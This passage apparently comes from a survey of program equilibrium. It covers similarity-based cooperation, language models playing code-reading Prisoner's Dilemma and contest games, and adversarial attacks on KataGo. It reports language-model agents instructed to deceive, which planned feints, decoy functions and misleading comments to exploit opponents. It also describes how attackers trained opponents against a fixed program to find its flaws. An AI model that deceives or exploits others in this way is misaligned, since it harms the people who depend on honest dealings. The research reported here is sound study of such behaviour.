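Programs may be able to cooperate even if all they learn about each other is one number measuring how different they are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. A mediator might supply the number, or the players might know that their programs come from the same code base.

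In the simplest version, each player submits a program with a threshold. Each program receives the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program, and cooperates if this sum is no greater than its own threshold. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, each program receives 1/4 plus its error. The program with threshold 1/2 then cooperates a quarter of the time, and the program with threshold 3/4 cooperates half the time.

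If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If player 1 then lowers its threshold by a small amount d to defect more often, the reported difference also rises by d, so its program defects with probability 2d. Player 2's threshold hasn't changed, so its program responds only to the larger difference and defects with probability d.

Oesterheld and colleagues use payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in this example. A player who defects instead of cooperating always gains 1 point, and the other player loses 3. If player 1 lowers its threshold, it gains 2d from its own defections but loses 3d from player 2's. This leaves it worse off, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

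With a temptation payoff of 5, it would not be, because player 1 would gain about 4d and still lose only about 3d. When a player's behaviour changes, the number has to change enough that the resulting loss outweighs the gain from temptation.

With a suitable measure, a similarity signal can support the same outcomes as full visibility, namely any that gives each player at least its threat point. The measure can simply be 0 if the players submitted the agreed pair of programs and 1 if they didn't. That amounts to having someone else run CliqueBot's comparison and report only the result.

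A natural measure of similarity can also make it easier to choose between equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, which isn't guaranteed when players can read each other's full code. The game must be symmetric, and each player's move must add a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other does. The measure must treat the players alike, rate copies as the most similar, and reveal little about very different programs.

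They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way. Full cooperation paid each player −1 and mutual defection −5. They trained two networks in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. Of these, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the preliminary training but became less cooperative while training against each other.

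### Telling language models how similar they are

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine large language models play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Before deciding, each model read a score from 0% to 100% for how similar it and the other player were. The researchers collected ten decisions from each model at each score.

Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero as the score rose further.

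Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues built an equilibrium concept on similar reasoning. A player considering a change of strategy assumes the other will make the same change with probability b. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, abandoning mutual cooperation then gives an expected payoff of 5 − 4b, so cooperation is better if b exceeds 1/2. This is the formula for a leak, with b in place of ε.

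The reason for cooperating is different, though, because a leak changes what the other player does, while a similarity score only indicates that the two players tend to decide alike. A model that defects after reading the score doesn't change the score. Rapoport's argument that two rational players will reach the same decision also relies on the players deciding alike, not on one influencing the other. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to cooperate for this reason. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason that the other player decides separately, so defection is better even when the score is 100%.

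In Oesterheld and colleagues' game, by contrast, a player who submits a less cooperative program changes the number that the opponent's program receives. The language models could defect without changing anything the other player saw. With such undetectable deviations available, mutual defection is the only equilibrium for players who treat each other's choices as independent.

The models also often failed to distinguish relevant scores from irrelevant ones. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more at higher scores. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified the scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

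When the researchers calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests, the level of cooperation depended heavily on the test. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models mostly cooperated and achieved about 72% of the possible gain over mutual defection. With scores based on very difficult exam questions, where their answers often differed, they almost always defected. But when the models read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they rated each other as highly similar even on the exam, and cooperated much more.

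## Contests between programs written by people and by language models

Researchers who understood the problem designed CliqueBot, FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot to achieve cooperation. But in an open contest, people can submit any program, including ones that ignore their opponents' code or contain mistakes.

### The 2013 tournament

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports a contest held that year among members of the forum LessWrong. The 21 entrants wrote their programs in the language Scheme. Each program played every other program once, and had ten seconds to choose a move after receiving its opponent's source code. A program scored 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

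Each program would have scored 40 points if all had cooperated and 20 if all had defected. The average was about 29. Margaret Sy's program won with 39 points, and the next two scored 38 and 36. All three ignored their opponents' code and moved at random.

Luck had a lot to do with this. Sy's program defected with 80% probability, so on average it would cooperate in four of its 20 matches, but it cooperated in only one. Three programs always cooperated, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. One reader later reran the tournament 100 times and posted the average scores.

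| Entry | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | Cooperated with constant cooperators; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| **selbram** | Copied the opponent's simulated move if the opponent passed an extra test | 34 | 36.2 |
| **Margaret Sy** | Defected 80% of the time, at random | 39 | 35.0 |
| **BloodyShrimp** | Simulated opponents and tried to exploit other simulators | 34 | 34.4 |
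| **NateBot** | Simulated opponents, with many special cases | 33 | 32.9 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Chose at random with equal probability | 36 | 32.5 |
| **rpglover64** | Chose at random with equal probability | 38 | 32.0 |
| **Three constant cooperators** | Always cooperated | 24–28 | 26.1 |

Reading code looks more useful in the reruns than in the original ranking, because BloodyShrimp's program and NateBot both beat the two coin-flippers. But the two leaders did well mainly by defecting. Selbram had expected to meet many similar programs and cooperate with them. Instead, selbram's program defected in all 20 of its original matches and scored 34. A defector gets 3 points against a cooperator and 1 against any other opponent, so seven opponents must have cooperated with it. Another reader checked their code and reported that five of the seven would have cooperated with any program that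 always defects.

Defecting makes sense when so many opponents fail to punish it. The tournament doesn't count against the theory of program equilibrium, because the entries weren't best replies to one another. With these payoffs, a program that cooperates with probability p earns 1 + p on average against a program that copies its opponent's simulated move. Sy's program would have averaged only 1.2 points per match in a field of such copiers, compared with 2 for a constant cooperator.

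Only the top score won, so entrants also had a reason to lower each other's scores. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains nothing by lowering an opponent's score. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting so that any opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and get 0 points instead of 1.

Many entrants also struggled to write programs that could interpret unfamiliar code. The program that came last decided whether to cooperate by searching its opponent's code for certain words. It cooperated with selbram's program because the code contained the word "quine", and it would have cooperated with a program that always defected because the code would have contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". Another program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran code. Simulating random programs was unreliable because they could cooperate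 in the simulation and then defect in the real match.

BloodyShrimp looked for a weakness in the simulators. Some of them ran an opponent's program against simplified copies of themselves, so BloodyShrimp's program defected if it noticed that the other program's code had changed size. In practice, it mostly caught programs that tested their opponents against very simple programs.

### Agents that learn to use predictions

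A programmer can also let a learning algorithm find the rule. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, did this with pairs of agents that could predict each other's moves. Four probabilities determined what an agent did: how often it predicted its opponent's move before choosing its own, and how often it cooperated without a prediction, after predicting cooperation, and after predicting defection.

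ε-grounded FairBot is one possible setting of these probabilities. To prevent an endless chain of predictions, Hutter required every agent to move without predicting at least once in a thousand times. The agents played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, adjusted their probabilities and played again, for 1,000 steps.

Agents that adjusted only to raise their payoff against the opponent's current behaviour always learned to defect. Those that also considered how the opponent would adjust in response usually learned to cooperate. Cooperation was almost certain when they expected the opponent's adjustments to be about three times their actual size.

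The simpler agents couldn't sustain cooperation even when they started with it. Hutter began some runs with both agents close to ε-grounded FairBot, but their cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that almost always copies, unconditional cooperation is slightly better than copying, because copying an occasional defection can provoke retaliation. The agents therefore began to rely less on predictions, which weakened the deterrent against defection.

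Hutter's agents have no memory of earlier moves, so they can cooperate in a single encounter once they have finished learning. The future still matters during learning, because an agent that considers its opponent's next adjustment is looking beyond the current game.

Anticipating the opponent worked less well in a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. An agent that expects its opponent to swerve has a reason to drive straight. If both drive straight, both get the worst payoff. Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, chicken has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and each player prefers a different one.

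In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) cite Hutter's study as evidence that transparent learning agents don't reach cooperation. But in the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, only the agents that ignored their opponents' learning failed to cooperate.

### How well language models predict cooperation

Language models can read code that was not written for them, a task that was the hardest part of the 2013 tournament. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner built a test of this ability, called SPARC, from 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategies come from an existing software library, range from 23 to 278 lines of code, and include 85 that use random numbers. A model reads a strategy and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each strategy to find the correct answer.

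Familiar names such as "Tit-for-Tat" could reveal the answer, so the researchers made two harder versions of the test. One removed the comments and replaced the strategies' names. The other also replaced the names of variables and functions with meaningless strings.

| Model | Original code | Names masked | Code obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
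| **DeepSeek-V3** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| **Mistral Small** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

The researchers asked the last three models to reason step by step. Without this, Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code was 40.2%, worse than guessing. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The models made more mistakes on strategies that used random numbers, which also caused trouble for the simulators in 2013.

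With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, 88% accuracy is enough to support cooperation. Suppose a player submits a program that uses a language model to predict the opponent's move and cooperates only if the model predicts cooperation. Let a be the probability that the prediction is correct, whatever the opponent does. An opponent that cooperates gets 3a on average. One that defects gets 5 when the model is wrong and 1 when it is right, for an average of 5 − 4a. Cooperating is therefore better for the opponent if a is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 88%, a cooperator gets an average of 2.64 and a defector 1.48.

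This calculation is too optimistic if opponents can choose programs that the model is likely to misread. A model with an average accuracy of 88% can still be exploited by a defecting program that it nearly always mistakes for a cooperator. FairBot avoids this danger by requiring a proof. SPARC's task is also easier than the one a player faces in a program game, because the strategies in the test don't read their opponents' code.

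### Rewriting programs between matches

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language-model agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents used Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, but received one of three instructions:

- The selfish agents had to maximise their own score.
- The cooperative agents also had to maximise their score, but as cooperatively as possible and without deceiving or harming the opponent. They could defend themselves against exploitation.
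- The deceptive agents could mislead the opponent wherever this helped their score, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

Each contest had ten meta-rounds. In each meta-round, each agent wrote a plan and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs then played ten rounds of a base game. The programs could read each other's current code as they played. Before writing its next program, each agent also saw the opponent's previous program and the full history of the contest. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

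The two base games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

Every type of agent did best against cooperative opponents. The selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents despite their instructions. Selfish agents earned the most in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended more on which agents were paired.

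The researchers used GPT-4o to classify what each agent was trying to do, giving it the agent's plan and program along with the opponent's plan and program from the previous meta-round. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, sometimes copied parts of it, and rarely tried to exploit a weakness. Deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often and were the only ones that often used feints, programs designed mainly to mislead. Selfish agents mixed defence with exploitation. Only 9.9% of the responses after the first meta-round had no clear connection to the opponent's previous program.

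In the Coin Game, for example, one deceptive agent noticed that its opponent followed a fixed rule for choosing which coin to chase, without using random numbers or looking at the agent's real decision rule. The agent planned to predict the opponent's next step for each of its own possible moves and choose the move with the best immediate result. It also planned to hide this behind harmless-looking function names, a decoy function and a misleading comment. The finished program makes the predictions, but it has no decoy function or comments.

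### Why the agents stopped reading code

The programs used their opponents' code most in the first meta-round, and much less after that. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured this by tracing how the opponent's text affected each program's calculations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler over time, and the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, the programs grew more complicated as the agents added rules for moving around the grid, then became slightly simpler at the end.

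The agents still read their opponents' previous programs between meta-rounds, so code continued to influence what they wrote. But when their programs could respond to earlier moves, there was less need for them to analyse code during the game, because tit-for-tat was simpler and worked well.

Each base game lasted ten rounds, and the agents met again in the next meta-round, so a defector could face retaliation within the same game or in the next one. The study therefore doesn't separate the effect of readable code from the effect of repeated play. A cleaner test would compare programs that can read each other's code with programs that can't, using single-round games between agents that never meet again.

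The agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma also knew how many rounds and meta-rounds there would be, so perfectly rational players who relied only on the threat of future punishment would defect throughout. Any cooperation may still have come from the models' training data rather than from readable code, because the models may have learned there that tit-for-tat is a good strategy. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that writing about such strategies in the training data may have influenced the programs.

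The same problem affects a smaller experiment in which two DeepSeek-V3 agents each wrote a program that was supposed to cooperate with similar code. The agents didn't coordinate beforehand, and their programs could compare features of the code without requiring an exact match. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions also suggested cooperating in the first round and falling back on tit-for-tat, which could produce much of this cooperation even if the programs never compared code.

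### Which agents would spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used replicator dynamics to estimate which types of agent would survive in a large population. They based the calculation on the average payoffs from each pairing of types.

In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over from every mixed starting point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depended on the starting shares. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program. The Coin Game has no equally simple and well-known strategy.

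In Duclaux and colleagues' simulated populations, DupocBot helped keep defectors from taking over. Here, the competing types were instructions to a language model, and those instructions don't guarantee that the resulting programs will punish defection.

### Interpreting code without proving anything

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' code. A neural network can't easily infer another network's strategy from its millions of parameters, partly because very different parameters can produce the same behaviour. Source code is shorter and has a structure that language models already handle well. A model can estimate what a program will do without the formal proof that FairBot needs.

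Their method improves two programs in turn:

1. The language model, o4-mini in their experiments, reads the opponent's program and writes a program to play against it.
2. Software runs the new program and returns any error messages, along with a record of the game and the scores.
3. The model uses this feedback to revise the program.
4. The other player then does the same, with the first player's new program as its fixed opponent.
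5. After several turns, the method selects the pair of programs with the highest combined score.

Lin and colleagues tested this on three games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In one, the best pair of moves gives each player 11, but if only one player makes their move from that pair, both can lose 30. The programs quickly found the best outcome in all three games. They did less well when two players had to meet on a grid to collect food together, where performance varied widely and fell in the later stages.

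None of these games gives a player a reason to betray the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same method could easily lead to defection, which is the best reply to any program that doesn't respond to what the other player submits.

The final step creates another problem, since a selfish player has no reason to accept a pair of programs just because their combined score is high. Lin and colleagues say that sharing code this way makes sense when players have no incentive to deceive each other, or when a single system is training against itself in a game of pure conflict. They discuss the Prisoner's Dilemma using FairBot and Löb's theorem instead of an experiment with language models.

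After the 2013 tournament, a reader of Mennen's results suggested letting entrants attach formal proofs about their programs for the tournament's software to check. An opponent would then no longer have to search for a proof or rely on its own interpretation of the code. A language model might write both the program and the proof, and a mistake in the proof would only cause the checker to reject it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't use formal verification, and they leave open whether programs written by language models can be formally verified.

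## Rivals who read code in order to beat it

The deceptive agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's contests read their opponents' code to find weaknesses, though they gained little from it. In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, finding weaknesses is the only reason to read an opponent's code.

### A game in which the reader wins

In *matching pennies*, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the sides match and loses one if they differ. Suppose player 1 submits a program that always produces a move and uses no random numbers. However complicated it is, player 2's program can run it to get its move and then show the other side, so player 1 loses every time.

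If player 1's program flips a fair coin instead, player 2 wins half the time whatever it does, so player 1 loses nothing on average. The flip has to happen when the program runs. Many programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value, and if that value is in the code, a reader can repeat the calculation. Player 2 also mustn't see the result before moving. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018), a study of information leaks, makes the general point that knowing the first player's action may help the second player choose a better strategy.

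A biased coin is only a partial defence. If player 1 shows heads 60% of the time, player 2 can always show tails, winning 60% of games and losing 40%, for an average gain of 0.2 points. Game theorists call player 1's average loss the *exploitability* of its strategy. It is the difference between the most a player can guarantee itself and what it gets when an opponent who knows its strategy replies optimally. The exploitability is 1 for the program without random numbers, 0.2 for the biased coin and 0 for the fair one.

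In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that always cooperates has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent that reads its code will defect and leave it with 0 when it could have secured 1. CliqueBot loses nothing, and neither does ε-grounded FairBot if ε is small enough, because the best reply to either is a program that cooperates with it. An opponent that defects against ε-grounded FairBot anyway can push the payoff of FairBot's owner slightly below 1, but only by giving up points itself. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player gains whatever the other loses.

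### Language models that read a fixed program

Most games are too complicated for anyone to calculate the best reply to a program, so the value of reading depends on the reader's skill. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, measured it for language models. In their experiment, a challenger model had five rounds to write and improve a program that would beat a fixed target program. Each round consisted of 30 games, and the model saw the results before revising its code. It worked under one of three conditions:

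- It received only the rules of the game.
- It also received a reconstruction of the target's code, which a language model had inferred from the target's behaviour.
- It received the target's true source code instead.

The targets were programs that language models had written for an earlier series of contests, which Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) describe in *CodeClash*. Each of four games had five targets: BattleSnake, in which snakes compete to survive on a grid; RoboCode, a tank battle; and Halite and RobotRumble, in which each player commands many units. The five challengers were GPT-5, GPT-oss-120b, DeepSeek-v3.2, Grok-4.1-fast and an OpenAI model smaller than GPT-5.

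All five models won most often with the true source code, less often with the reconstruction, and least often with no code, though GPT-5's overall results were nearly the same in all three conditions. The true source gave GPT-5 a large advantage in the first round, which shrank as it learned to beat the same targets from the results alone. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast barely improved without the code, so for them the advantage lasted through all five rounds.

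Rahmani and colleagues also found that code helped a model most against the targets it had struggled to beat without it. Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact. They calculate the gain by subtracting the win rate without code, so bad luck in that condition makes the gain look bigger. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of tournaments. The main text gives 540 and the appendix 720, but five models, 20 targets, three conditions and three repetitions would make 900.

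The experiment may understate what a determined rival could do. The challengers were told to write robust programs and avoid exploits that would work only against the exact code they had seen. A rival who needs to win only once, against one known program, has no reason to follow that advice.

### Hiding the code

Keeping the code secret offers limited protection, because a program's behaviour reveals a lot about it. In the main part of *RevengeBench*, twelve language models tried to reconstruct 75 hidden programs by watching them play. The models could also write opponents to provoke revealing moves. In BattleSnake, for example, GPT-5 inferred that one target avoided unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food, and preferred vertical moves when two routes were equally short.

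Rahmani and colleagues scored each reconstruction by comparing its moves with the target's in the same situations. Starting from a simple program, the best model closed 72% of the gap and the weakest 34%. Programs that played better were no harder to reconstruct.

The targets didn't change or try to conceal their strategies, which made the task easier. Secrecy also works better in a single encounter, as long as the rival hasn't watched the program play anyone else. But a player whose program nobody can read can change its behaviour undetected, and by Duclaux and colleagues' theorem, mutual defection is then the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

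### When both sides can look

In the *CodeClash* contests, language models write and revise programs that compete over 15 rounds. The models normally can't see their opponents' code, but Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model received a copy of its opponent's program from the previous round before each round of editing. Three models took part, and each pair played ten tournaments.

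| Model | Rounds won with visible code | Change from hidden code | Rounds in which it looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 74.6% | +7.8 points | 12.8% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 53.2% | −1.8 points | 99.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 22.7% | −5.5 points | 52.9% |

GPT-5 gained the most and looked the least. Yang and colleagues conclude that inspecting an opponent's code often doesn't necessarily bring a competitive advantage. The differences may also be partly chance, because each model played only 20 tournaments and the rounds within a tournament are far from independent. (The main text says that the game was Core War, while the appendix says Halite.)

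Seeing their rivals' code couldn't have helped all three models win more often, because whenever one wins a round, another fails to win it. The code they saw was also one round old, whereas the targets in *RevengeBench* never changed.

The models often failed to use the information they had. In the ordinary contests, they could study detailed records of earlier games, but most only read the first lines or calculated a win rate. Every model outside the Claude Sonnet family made changes that its analysis didn't support in more than 65% of rounds. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a model that analyses its opponents more carefully might benefit more from reading their code.

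### A Go program that beats champions and loses to weak players

A rival can find a program's weaknesses without understanding how it works, by training an opponent against a copy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Wang and colleagues trained a second network in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well.

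Their first trained opponent exploited a mistake in how KataGo ended games. The researchers added a rule that prevented the mistake, and the same opponent then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new opponent against the repaired program, and it learned to exploit a more serious flaw in how KataGo evaluates certain positions. KataGo lost 97% of its games to this opponent, even with enough search to make it much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

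This opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by inducing blunders that a person would avoid. For most of each lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often did not fall until one move before the decisive loss.

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go. A trained opponent's results against a program give a lower bound, because the best possible strategy against that program would do at least as well. KataGo's average results against strong players had not indicated how high that bound would be.

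### What the attackers needed to see

Wang and colleagues needed only to run a copy of the network on positions of their choice. They didn't read its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Once the trained opponent existed, other attackers could use it with less access to the network.

| What the attacker used | Result |
|---|---|
| A running copy of KataGo's network | The trained opponent won 97% of games against KataGo |
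| Records of the trained opponent's games, then ordinary play | A human expert won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot |
| Ordinary play against a program it had not trained on | The trained opponent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo |

The human expert, one of the researchers, learned the strategy from the records and used it without help from a computer. Other people have since beaten several top Go programs the same way. So withholding the weights would not have protected KataGo from an attacker who could run the program, and withholding a similar program entirely doesn't protect it once people know the strategy.

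ε-grounded FairBot must also be able to run its opponent. A player who lets others run its program so that they can cooperate with it also enables them to train an opponent against it.

KataGo's code had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used the program, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. Many readers can examine a program for years and miss a flaw that a targeted search will find.

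### Repairing the program

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that occur in the attack. The original trained opponent soon stopped winning, but after further training against the improved KataGo, it was winning again, in 47% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tried two other defences. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness. The new program played at roughly the level of the best humans. Newly trained opponents often beat programs using each of the three defences.

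| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2023** | 4,096 | 47% |
| **The same, December 2023** | 4,096 | 65% |
| **The same, May 2024** | 65,536 | 56% |
| **KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence** | 65,536 | 42% |
| **Program with a different type of network** | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. A new opponent that had used less than 5% as much computing as the program hardened over nine rounds won 81% of games when that program used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% when the program used 4,096.

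Learning to resist a known attack takes relatively little computing. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. The newest version of KataGo in their study dates from May 2024, so these results don't show how well a current one would resist attacks.

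The attackers' main advantage was that they moved last, training against a program that stayed fixed. A player who publishes a program before a single encounter gives rivals the same advantage. Tennenholtz's setting is safer in this respect because the players submit their programs without seeing each other's. Only the opposing program reads the code, and it has to find any weakness while it runs. The danger therefore grows with the time between publishing a program and using it.

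### Driving straight first

Even a flawless program can lose because of this order of events, as in Chicken, the game in which each driver wants the other to swerve. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Other swerves | Other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Drive straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose player 1 publishes a program that always drives straight, and player 2 reads it before writing their own. Player 2 can swerve and get 1 or drive straight and get 0, so player 2 swerves and player 1 gets 5. Player 2 understood the other program perfectly and replied as well as possible. If player 2 had been unable or had refused to read the program, player 1's commitment would not have influenced player 2's choice.

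Player 1 could have published a fairer program, which swerves if the other program is an exact copy and otherwise drives straight. Player 2's best reply would then be to submit a copy, and both would get 3. But player 1 prefers the 5 from driving straight while player 2 swerves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving first encourages cooperation instead, because a player who publishes first gets 3 with CliqueBot and only 1 with a program that always defects.

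If both players hurry to commit, both may submit programs that always drive straight, and both then get 0.

Revealing a commitment can also be less hostile. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example in which player A is cautious and chooses the option with the best guaranteed outcome. Player B truthfully reveals how it would respond if A chose the other option. The disclosure changes A's choice and raises B's payoff from 2 to 3.

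The fair outcome in chicken is still a program equilibrium. If both players submit the program that swerves only for a copy of itself, a player who switches to any other program faces an opponent who drives straight, and gets at most 1 instead of 3. But the same program crashes into one that always drives straight, so a player who submits it has to accept that risk in advance. A player who sees an always-straight program before choosing will want to submit one that swerves. Players protect themselves by committing to a program before they see the rival's, even though the program itself will read the rival's code.

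### What a guarantee covers

CliqueBot, FairBot and DupocBot never cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma while their opponent defects. The proofs of this apply to ideal programs in a game where cooperating and defecting are the only moves, so they don't cover bugs in the software that runs the programs.

Suppose DupocBot's proof checker has a bug that makes it accept one kind of invalid proof. A rival who reads the code and notices the bug could submit a program that defects even though the checker accepts a "proof" that it cooperates. DupocBot would cooperate and get 0. The theorem would still be true, but it would not describe the program that ran. Public contracts that hold money face the same danger.

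The model can also leave out moves that are possible in practice, such as the delaying tactic of Quinn's program in the 2013 tournament. An opponent that was safe from betrayal could still lose points to this tactic.

Cooperating with a wider range of unfamiliar programs tends to make these problems worse, because it takes more machinery, which gives a hostile reader more places to look for a flaw. CliqueBot has three lines and only compares text, so it has little to attack. DupocBot needs a proof checker and a search procedure. A program that asks a language model whether its opponent will cooperate depends on a large neural network, which may have blind spots like KataGo's.

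### Where randomness helps

Flipping a coin is a complete defence in matching pennies because the only weakness there is being predictable. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who flips a coin to decide whether to cooperate gets an average of 0.5 against a reader who defects, while always defecting would guarantee 1.

Randomizing doesn't help in chicken either. Suppose a player publishes a program that drives straight with probability q. The reader gets 3 − 2q on average by swerving and 5 − 5q by driving straight, so swerving is better once q exceeds 2/3. The publisher then gets 3 + 2q on average, which is highest when q is 1, so the best program to publish is completely predictable.

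Go doesn't require random moves either. Both players see the whole board, so in principle a fixed strategy can be safe even if the opponent knows it. KataGo lost because it misjudged positions, and choosing randomly among moves it wrongly rated as good would not have corrected that.

Private randomness can even prevent cooperation, as it did for Cooper and colleagues' three pirates.

### Revealing information only in return for a commitment

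A player may want to reveal enough to make an agreement possible without giving a rival the means to attack. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) addresses this problem by letting each player submit a device that discloses their private information only if the other player's device makes a suitable commitment.

Suppose two countries are in a dispute and each knows only its own military strength. Both would prefer a settlement that reflects their strengths to a war, but a country that reveals its strength may also reveal its weak points. With conditional disclosure, a country's program reveals this information only after checking that the other country's program is committed to the settlement and will disclose its own information in return.

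DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices and give conditions under which the players reach an outcome where no other outcome is better for both. They also show how to build the devices as programs that read each other's code.

Conditional disclosure protects the private information, but not the program that controls access to it. The other side must be able to read the part of the code that makes the commitment, so a bug there is as visible as a bug in DupocBot. The commitment also has to cover everything the recipient might do with the information later, because the recipient can keep a copy. Conditional disclosure doesn't help against a rival who has already committed to driving straight, since that threat works without any information about the other player.

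## Smart contracts, which anyone can read and which run as written

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, where anyone can read it and normally no one can change it. It can hold money and pay it out according to its code. Two strangers who will meet only once can therefore read a contract beforehand and expect that code to run.

### How a blockchain fixes a program

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers with different owners maintain together. Publishing and using a contract takes four steps:

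1. The author publishes the code, and the computers in the network store it under a fixed address.
2. A user sends an instruction to that address, often with money attached.
3. The computers run the stored code on the instruction and agree on the result.
4. The result, including any payment, becomes part of the shared record.

If one computer ran different code and got a different result, the others would reject that result. To cheat, someone would have to control a large part of the network. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that organisations sometimes claim to run one program when others suspect them of running another, and lists blockchains among the technologies that address this problem.

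A blockchain does the job of the single computer in Tennenholtz's setting, but the players don't have to trust that computer's owner.

Blockchains don't keep code or data confidential by default, so a contract can't by itself use the complete defence in matching pennies, which was to flip a coin in secret.

### Deposits in a one-off exchange

Suppose two strangers want to swap digital tokens, and the same blockchain records who owns both. Each can send their token to a contract, which completes the swap once it holds both. If one token doesn't arrive in time, the contract returns the other. Neither person can cheat, because the contract makes both transfers itself.

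Deposits help when the players have to act for themselves and the contract can only observe what they do. Take the usual Prisoner's Dilemma and suppose each player first locks 3 points in a contract. The contract returns the deposit of a player who cooperates and destroys the deposit of one who defects. The payoffs become:

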